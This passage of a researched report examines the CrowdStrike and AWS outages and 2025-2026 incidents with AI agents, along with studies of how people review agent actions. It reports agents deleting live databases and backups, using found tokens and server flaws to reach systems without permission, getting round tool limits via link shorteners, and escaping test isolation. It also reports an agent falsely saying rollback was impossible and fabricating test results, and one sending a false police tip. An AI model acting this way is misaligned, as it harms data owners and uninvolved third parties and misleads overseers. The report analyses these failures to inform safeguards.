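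Delta Air Lines makes a similar argument in court, alleging that a test on one computer would have revealed the fault (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence but did not rule on whether the allegation was true. CrowdStrike's own account of the crash makes the allegation plausible.

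Nearly two dozen former employees had also told the news site Semafor that the company put speed before quality, but CrowdStrike denied this to the subcommittee. Investors made a similar allegation in a lawsuit, which a judge dismissed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). That case was about whether executives had misled investors, so the dismissal is weak evidence about whether the testing was adequate.

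Releasing updates in stages limits the damage from a faulty file but delays updates for most computers. Suppose CrowdStrike sends a file to 10,000 of 8.5 million computers, sends it to another 10% an hour later, and sends it to the rest an hour after that. A fault that appears within the first hour crashes at most 10,000 computers, or about 0.1% of the total. But almost 90% of the computers get every update two hours late, including urgent ones. At 10 to 12 updates a day, a new one starts about every two hours. If each release takes much longer than that, several updates will be in progress at once, and it will be harder to tell which one caused a fault.

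CrowdStrike now releases content files in stages too. It tests each file internally, then sends it to customers who chose to be early adopters, and then to those on the general release. Customers can also delay updates to sensitive systems further or refuse them altogether. Meyers confirmed that CrowdStrike cannot override this choice, even for an urgent threat. A customer who waits therefore accepts a greater risk of attack.

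The company also fixed each fault that led to the crash. The sensor now supplies all 21 values and checks the length of the list before reading from it. The validator rejects rules that test more fields than the sensor supplies, and CrowdStrike tests every new rule instead of only the first of each type.

The industry already knew about some of these precautions. Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, moving code out of the kernel and building a way for computers to return to a working state automatically. Automatic recovery would have been especially useful in 2024 because it can work on a computer that cannot stay online long enough to receive help.

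### How AWS erased an address

Computers on the internet connect to each other using numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into these addresses, and a program that gets no address back cannot connect.

DynamoDB is an AWS database used by many customers and by many of AWS's own services. In each region, hundreds of machines called load balancers distribute its requests. AWS constantly adds and removes capacity, so it updates the load balancers' addresses automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two types of program that do this. A Planner regularly writes a plan listing the addresses to use and how much traffic each should get. Three Enactors then apply the latest plan to the DNS records. They run in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

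The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several processes acted first. For example, suppose someone opens a shared document, checks that it is the latest version and is called away. A colleague then saves a newer version. The first person returns and, relying on the outdated check, saves the old version over the new one.

On the night of 19 October 2025, something similar happened in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The plan numbers below are only for illustration:

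1. The first Enactor checked that plan 110 was newer than the plan in use, and began applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses.
2. It ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 145 to every address.
3. The second Enactor finished and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It did not repeat its check.
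5. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was so old. But plan 110 was now in use, so the main address record became empty.

AWS's summary, published three days later, left some questions open. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asked why the first Enactor had been so slow and why the clean-up had deleted records that were in use. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained more in a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor must obtain a lock, which is a temporary exclusive right to change a record. If another Enactor holds the lock, the Enactor waits and tries again. The first Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell further behind each time. AWS had added the clean-up because it was worried about running out of records, since every plan created a complete new set.

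### Why the automation could not repair the record

The Enactors constantly apply new plans, so the next one should soon have filled the empty record, but a precaution prevented this. Whenever an Enactor changed the plan in use, it also had to save a pointer to the previous plan so that an operator could switch back quickly. DNS had to accept both changes or neither. Because the current plan had been deleted, the pointer had nothing to point to. The software could not handle that case, so every new plan failed.

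Having three Enactors did not help, because all three ran the same software. Running several copies of a program protects against a broken machine but not against a fault in the program.

Engineers had to restore the record by hand, but first they had to find the cause. The team responsible was receiving hundreds of alarms, and the one that pointed directly to the fault was lost among them, as the useful warnings were on the Citigroup trader's screen. The engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes. Many of their repair tools needed a working Enactor, and the records had long random names that were hard for tired people to tell apart. The engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. Some customers had to wait another 15 minutes because computers along the way had stored the empty answer.

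### How the failure spread

AWS rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A management program checks each physical machine every few minutes and renews a record, called a lease, that allows the machine to accept new virtual servers. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire during the outage. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but customers could not start new ones.

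When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that each renewal timed out before it finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management machines to clear their queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

The system that connects new servers to the network then had its own backlog, so new servers started but could not communicate. Health checks on AWS's load balancers tested some of these servers too early and marked them as faulty. The results switched between failing and passing, and the software kept removing working equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks and caused the software to remove even more equipment. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which ended the connection errors.

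Customers also could not open support cases during the first three hours. The support site had moved to another region as intended, but an account information system was sending it invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to ignore that system if it sent no responses, but not if it sent invalid ones, so the site blocked legitimate users. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a similar weakness, because its designers had not expected a receiver without a signal to keep sending new positions.

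| Service in the Northern Virginia region | Time from first problems to recovery |
|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| Load balancers | 8 hours 39 minutes |
| Starting new EC2 servers | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| Last of the Redshift data warehouses | 28 hours 18 minutes |

The data warehouses took longest to recover, partly because of their own automated repair system. When their login credentials expired, the system began replacing the underlying servers, but AWS could not start the replacements, and the warehouses remained unavailable until it could.

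### What AWS changed

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region by 5:38 a.m., before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. The existing addresses continued to work, but AWS could no longer adjust them automatically. It could do without automatic adjustments because it plans DynamoDB's capacity weeks or months ahead. AWS had a fix by 22 October and released it in stages, installing it in one region on 24 October and in all of them by 28 October.

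Testing the repair was difficult because an ordinary test might run a million times without producing the unlucky order of events. Howard's team therefore built a mathematical model of the system and had a computer search its possible states for any that broke the rules, as Rushby and colleagues had done for an autopilot. The original design was correct, but the software had gradually departed from it. A model built at the beginning might not have prevented the outage unless somebody had kept comparing it with the software. Amazon's AI assistant helped compare the two and found the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model. But when it searched the logs for the start of the outage, it mistook an effect of the fault for its cause.

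AWS also promised to set a hard limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, test the EC2 recovery process, and better control incoming work when queues are long.

### The price of each safeguard in speed

Both companies relied on an automatic check that was quick and usually right. CrowdStrike's validator compared the file with an incorrect definition, while AWS's Enactor made a correct comparison too early. Other safeguards take longer or need more preparation:

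| Safeguard | CrowdStrike | AWS | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Approved the faulty file | Approved a plan that later became outdated | Very little |
| Test on a real machine | Would probably have revealed the fault | Would probably have missed the race | Minutes, for a simple test |
| Staged release | Would have limited the crashes to the first group | Could have limited the outage to part of the region | Hours or longer for the last group |
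| Automatic rollback | Would have needed to work on a crashing computer | Existed in part, but blocked the repair | No delay before release |

AWS could have had the Enactor repeat its check immediately before each change, with almost no loss of speed. This would have stopped plan 110 from replacing plan 145, as long as no other Enactor could make a change between the check and the update.

A staged release helps only if a fault appears early and a person or program stops the later stages. Knight Capital had installed its code in stages and still missed a server. At AWS, the faulty software had already run for years without trouble, so testing it in one region first might not have revealed the race condition. Dividing a region into separate parts, each with its own addresses, Planner and Enactors, would have helped more. AWS was already dividing DynamoDB in this way but had not yet reached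 the DNS system. However, the added complexity may cause more small failures, and planning capacity is harder for many small parts than for one large one.

Rollback doesn't delay the release of a change, but it requires an intact earlier version and a way to reach it when the main system has failed. AWS's clean-up deleted the version in use, and the rollback mechanism then interfered with applying a new one. An AI agent that deletes a company's data and backups also leaves the company without an intact version to restore.

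Companies can be cautious with less delay to urgent changes if they separate those from routine ones. Howard said that most of the Planner's new plans were for routine changes in capacity or traffic that weren't urgent, and that the race would not have occurred if the Planner had produced fewer plans. AWS has considered a slow lane for routine changes and a fast lane for emergencies, such as moving traffic away from a failing data centre. CrowdStrike could divide its content files in a similar way. But a fast lane that is rarely used may fail in an emergency, so Howard also saw a case for sending everything through one system that runs every day.

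## AI agents acting on live systems, 2025 and 2026

DynamoDB lost its address because two programs ran steps that engineers had written, but in an unlucky order. An AI agent chooses its own steps. The user describes a task in ordinary language, a language model generates a command, other software runs it, and the model uses the result to generate the next command, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. An agent can therefore take a harmful action that nobody wrote in advance. Power Peg was in Knight Capital's code for nine years, where a technician could have found and removed it, but the command that erased a small company's data in April 2026 did not exist until a model generated it. Engineers cannot inspect such a command before release, but they can decide what the agent's access allows it to do.

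### A freeze in words only

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was no more than 12 days into an experiment with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the agent deleted a live database despite the freeze and repeated instructions not to make changes. It also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

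When Lemkin wanted to restore the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin wrote in a post reprinted by LatestLY that the rollback did work, and Fortune (2025) describes him recovering the data by hand. The agent's false answer could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

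The model failed by generating a destructive command despite instructions not to. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent had the same access to the database during the freeze as before it. A freeze enforced by software would have removed the agent's permission to change the database until Lemkin restored it.

The difference grows with the length of the work. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disregarding an instruction at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over 2,000 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

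1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A better model might have a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step, which lowers the total to about 2%. A company with 1,000 such projects would still expect about 20 of them to go wrong. The agent's error rate matters much less if it has no permission to delete the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. According to Fortune, the company also improved its rollback system and was developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code. NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem.

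The separate databases prevent an agent working on a test copy from reaching the live one. Rollback makes a deletion easy to undo but doesn't prevent it. The planning mode works only if the user remembers to select it, and pilots and ships' officers have often been wrong about which mode their systems were in.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Nine months later, an agent deleted another company's live data, and this time it also deleted the backups. The company was PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026 and says the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

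The main source for what followed is Crane's own post, as summarised in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database*:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had were not the ones the system expected.
2. It found an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account without a password. The token gave access to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
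3. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, apparently to clear the mismatch.
4. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, and all of it went within nine seconds.

PocketOS's staff had not realised that the token allowed such a deletion. Hackread calls it a root token, one with full rights over the account. So the agent could reach the live system, although its task concerned the staging copy.

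Crane blamed the model only in part and described "systemic failures" that went beyond one mistaken command, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. One was that Railway, the hosting company, allowed a single call to its system to wipe the backups along with the data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

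Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost. Computing mentions months of data and a 30-hour outage, while The Verge says the data was eventually recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less reliable source that gets the date wrong, may explain the difference. It says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but a full reconstruction would take weeks. If this is right, PocketOS spent most of the outage without help from anyone who could undo the deletion. Crane's post had 4.5 million views, and a customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

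The agent could have stopped at the mismatch and asked Crane what to do. A careful contractor who found a key in a drawer would ask before using it. Several limits outside the model would also have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

| Limit | Effect at PocketOS | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A token valid only in the staging environment | Railway would have refused the command | Somebody has to issue and manage more tokens |
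| Backups under a separate account | The live data would have gone, but PocketOS could have restored a copy | Extra storage, and the loss of anything newer than the last backup |
| Delayed deletion, with the volume recoverable for a few days | Crane could have cancelled it | Customers pay for storage they no longer want |
| Confirmation of each deletion by a person | Crane could have refused | Interruptions, and a prompt that people may approve without reading |

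The first three would have worked even if no one was paying attention. The fourth resembles Citigroup's soft blocks, and its value depends on how carefully people read what an agent asks them to approve.

The table understates how much data a company can lose despite having backups. A company that backs up its data every midnight loses everything added since then, which averages 12 hours of bookings if a deletion is equally likely at any time. For a car rental firm, this is disruptive, but much less so than losing months of bookings.

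PocketOS lost its data in one command, so a limit on running totals, which could have stopped Knight Capital's router partway through, would not have helped. For actions like this, the limit has to apply to the type of action, such as deletion, rather than to the number of actions or their total value.

Narrow permissions do make an agent less useful. People use agents because agents keep going when something small is wrong, and one that stops at every mismatched password saves little time. But deleting a storage volume is rare in most programming work, so requiring separate permission for it would seldom interrupt the work.

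### What a "confession" is worth

After each deletion, the user asked the agent to explain itself. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin prompted it to score its own behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. Crane's post was titled "An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing."

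The model generates these answers as plausible continuations of a conversation in which a user has just described a disaster and demanded a reason. People asked to explain a disaster they caused often say that they panicked, so the answer is plausible, but it is not evidence that anything like panic occurred or caused the deletion. The Verge was right to advise skepticism about the details of the PocketOS case that came from the chatbot.

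The Replit case gives a specific reason for doubt, because the same agent had just been wrong about whether a rollback was possible. It could have used its tools to check that, but it had no comparable way to examine why it had produced an earlier command.

People give unreliable accounts too. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. Aircraft accident investigators therefore compare what the crew says with recorded data. For an agent, the equivalent data are the log of commands it ran, the permissions attached to its token and the hosting company's record of what it deleted. An agent's explanation can still be useful if it points to a command that investigators can find in the log.

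The word "confession" also affects who gets the blame, because readers who think the culprit has come forward may not ask why a single token could delete the backups.

### A shop run by an agent

In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic gave the agent, nicknamed Claudius, money to spend, and it chose the stock, ordered it from wholesalers and set the prices.

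In *Project Vend*, the developer Willison reprints part of the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The machine held about 10 of each product per slot, and the inventory held about 30 of each. The instructions included the line "Do not make orders excessively larger than this."

The shop lost money over time. According to Anthropic, employees goaded the agent into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point the agent also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

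The model failed when it accepted a customer's argument for an unreasonable price. But the limit on orders, like Lemkin's freeze, was only a sentence in the instructions, and "excessively" left the agent to decide what it meant. A program could have rejected any order for more than 30 of one product and any price below cost. If the shop bought 40 cubes at $60 each and a customer talked the agent into selling them for $45 each, the shop would lose $600. A minimum price of $60 would prevent this however good the customer's argument was.

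A fixed minimum price would block sales below cost, which shops sometimes have good reason to make, such as when food is about to expire. The owner could allow a small weekly budget for such sales. The booksellers' programs also lacked sensible price limits, but nobody was trying to exploit them. Claudius had customers who enjoyed looking for weaknesses, and an instruction is an especially poor substitute for a limit when dealing with such people.

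The experiment did contain one effective limit, which was its size. A shop with a refrigerator and a few baskets could not lose much.

The Decoder reports that in phase two the shop became profitable and mostly stopped having weeks with negative margins. Anthropic and Andon Labs had upgraded the model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius by setting business goals and approving strategies. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

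The boss is also an agent built on a language model, so it may accept the same bad argument as the first agent, just as Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone. A rule that rejects prices below cost does not have this weakness. Still, the shop did improve, and judging current agents by the tungsten cubes would be a mistake.

### Claude on real websites

Customers at the shop knew they were dealing with an AI, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on the websites of people who had no part in its tests. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US.

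Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarises the main examples:

| Model and task | What stood in the way | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages | Nothing that covered forms | Sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a scientific analysis | It could not reach a tool hosted by a university | Found a script that returned any file on request, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server |
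| Claude Mythos 5, using a local government's property map | The map offered only its normal functions | Took access tokens from the map's settings file and sent requests directly to the server behind it |
| Claude Mythos 5, a researcher's statistics project | A state agency charged a fee for the data | Took a token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |

Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports another case, in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

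Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent acted similarly when it met a mismatch and used a token it had found. Persistence also makes an agent good at its job. Finding another route to a missing file solves a problem if the file is public, but is unauthorised access if it is not. The model has to tell these cases apart while doing the task, often with little information about what a server's owner would permit.

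The false tip had a different cause. Anthropic had barred the agent from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The agent reached a page about an unsolved killing and wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" on the street named there, although the page contained no description. The agent left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but said this view might change.

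The police had no way of knowing that. They said the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, but ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that they did not explain why. A filter that recognises worthless tips would work again, but if this tip went to spam by chance, the next one could take up a detective's time.

Anthropic's list of forbidden actions was long and sensible, but it did not cover forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer. If the testing software had let the agent read pages but blocked it from sending anything, this gap would not have mattered. Researchers would then have had to test form-filling on copies of websites, which takes more work than choosing real pages at random.

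The link-shortening cases show that software limits can also have gaps. If a tool blocks a list of forbidden sites but checks only the address it receives, it will open a short link that redirects to one of them. Limits have to apply to the site the agent finally reaches as well as the address it starts from.

### Seventy-two days

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company alerted the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic's own report says it shared the finding on 8 October, which may refer to the meeting. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

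Knight's staff saw a strange position within minutes and Citigroup's trader found the error in 15 minutes, because both firms were losing their own money. Anthropic had no similar loss when a police department received a bad tip. Any harm would have fallen on people who did not know that an AI was involved, as it did with the benefit claimants in Michigan.

Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. AWS similarly switched off its Planner and Enactors everywhere before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. Anthropic could suspend access because evaluations can wait, but a business whose customers depend on an agent may find it much harder to switch the agent off.

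Anthropic said that its new tools blocked all of the described cases in testing. That test is necessary, but engineers who study a set of incidents will naturally build a filter that stops them, so it doesn't show whether the tools would stop new kinds of incidents. CrowdStrike's new rule failed in the one field that the earlier rules had not used. Anthropic acknowledged that training models to behave well is not sufficient, at least in the short term, and it is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

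### Tests that reached the outside world

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured, and the targets it could reach were real. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than some it had reported earlier.

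There is less reason to blame the model here, at least at the start. An agent that relies on the description of its surroundings in its instructions is like the Royal Majesty's officers, who relied on a map that looked right. As with the officers, it matters whether later signs should have led it to doubt that description. The safeguard that failed was the isolation of the test environment, which the people running the tests thought was in place.

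The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the agent took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

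In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment during a security evaluation and breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, The Straits Times reports. In May of that year, Google's Gemini guessed login details and got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Bot Mutiny notes that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it, and that Google says the model stopped each time.

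In nearly all such tests, the developers had removed the safeguards that released models have, because they wanted to measure what the model could do. The results help show what happens when a capable agent has a goal, an open connection and no limits on how it uses that connection, but they are therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will attack a website.

Anthropic has since added a hard limit. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that flags suspect actions, such as attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is less certain to work than withholding a permission, because a classifier can fail to recognise something new.

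### What the counts can show

It is natural to ask how often agents do such things, and whether the rate is rising. Public incident databases cannot answer either question, because they record what somebody noticed, published and submitted. Roughly,

recorded incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share that becomes public

The number of failures added to the database each year can rise even as agents become safer. Suppose agents carry out 2 million tasks in a year, one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and 5% of those failures become public. The database gains 10 entries. The next year, agents carry out 10 million tasks and only one in 20,000 goes badly wrong, but 8% of the failures become public because journalists have become interested. The database gains 40 entries that year, although the failure rate has halved.

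Probably only a small share of these failures becomes public, and some kinds are certainly more likely to than others. Lemkin and Crane both posted to large audiences about their losses, but a company that restores its data from a backup in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone. The Philadelphia police learned that the tip was false only because Anthropic looked for such cases and reported this one.

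The entries also depend on their sources. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as one incident with five reports, so counting reports would count it five times. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in that organisation's incident monitor, is labelled as AI-generated. It attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", so a count of causes based on such summaries would miss the token and the backups. News reports also contain errors. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's actions, when Anthropic had said only that it briefed the White House.

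Incident databases can show that a type of failure happens and under what conditions. A company can't estimate its own risk from two deleted databases in nine months, but those cases are reason enough to check where its backups are.

Developers' own records are better because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Even these give very different answers depending on what one divides by:

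| Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unsanctioned effects on real people or organisations | 43 runs of one UK test | 1 in 5 |
| 3 cases of unauthorised access | about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 cases of unauthorised access | about 481 million transcripts in its wider search | 1 in 120 million |

The last figure looks reassuring mainly because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which an agent cannot break into anything. A first scan passed only 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for closer review. The UK figure comes from a hacking test in which the agent had internet access and its safeguards were turned off. Neither figure shows how agents behave on everyday office tasks, such as booking a flight.

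Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that included the fourth break-in. On 9 September, the company published the results of a wider search, which found no further cases as serious as those four, but it did not discover the false tip until 19 days later. The tip may have been too minor for the search to flag, or the search may not have covered it at all.

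The most useful figure would be the number of harmful actions attempted per million actions in ordinary use, including blocked attempts. Aviation has long collected reports of near misses, such as the pilot's report from the approach to Atlanta. A classifier that blocks actions before they run could produce this figure automatically if its operator also published how many actions it examined.

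## How well people check the actions of AI agents

A request to confirm the deletion might have saved PocketOS's data, if somebody had read it before responding. Programming agents commonly pause before they run a command or change a file, and the user approves or refuses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work, cites another study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. But users tire of being asked and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, calls this "approval fatigue".

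### One dangerous command among many

In the largest experiment on approval prompts, only about one person in seven refused a dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

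Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, or 13.6%. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
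| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, so adding a person raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had refused 13.6% of those, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

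This small gain depends on letting either the person or the check stop a command. If the testers could have overruled the check, and had approved the same commands as before, only 143 would have been stopped. The real result would probably be better, because people would look harder at a command that a program had just blocked. Still, giving a person the final decision can make a good automatic check less effective. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, but found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

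The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, and it fits the laboratory finding that people miss a late failure more often than an early one. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been more likely to click quickly from the start.

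Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many of its customers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People protecting their own data would probably do better, but to match the automated check they would have to catch over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

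More seriously, the article gives no figures for harmless commands in this experiment. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so the check evidently lets most work continue, but this figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were necessary.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and users know they matter. Someone who reviews one database change a day will probably pay more attention than a tester at the fifty-first prompt.

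### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the same article. This doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The experiment is more informative because the right answer to the altered prompt was always to refuse. After 50 prompts, the testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, not much more than the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. The two groups differ, but the comparison suggests that by then the content of a prompt made little difference to whether testers approved it.

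The same product's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The agent presents a plan once, in ordinary language, while users still have in mind what they asked for. Users probably reject many plans only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers, but it does suggest that they read the plans. However, a plan may not cover a problem that the agent runs into partway through its task, as happened at PocketOS.

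Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time turned permission prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those, and prompts that told the user too little were a factor in 31, with some reports involving both. People who turn prompts off may be choosing sensibly between two bad options, since leaving them on can mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

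Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own settings, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use.

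Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code.

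Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is not explained simply by heavier users hearing about more incidents and approving more actions. The answers are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, suspiciously fast and otherwise doubtful ones.

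### Checking the finished work

Reviewing a result might be easier than approving commands one at a time, because the reviewer can test the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, with failing supplied tests and a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not detect. Participants were told in the instructions that passing those tests did not guarantee correct code.

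The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. Few of them had simply accepted the code:

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
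| Fixed it after such a check | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by less targeted means. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero. In 23 tasks, participants checked only in general ways that gave them no independent evidence, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code.

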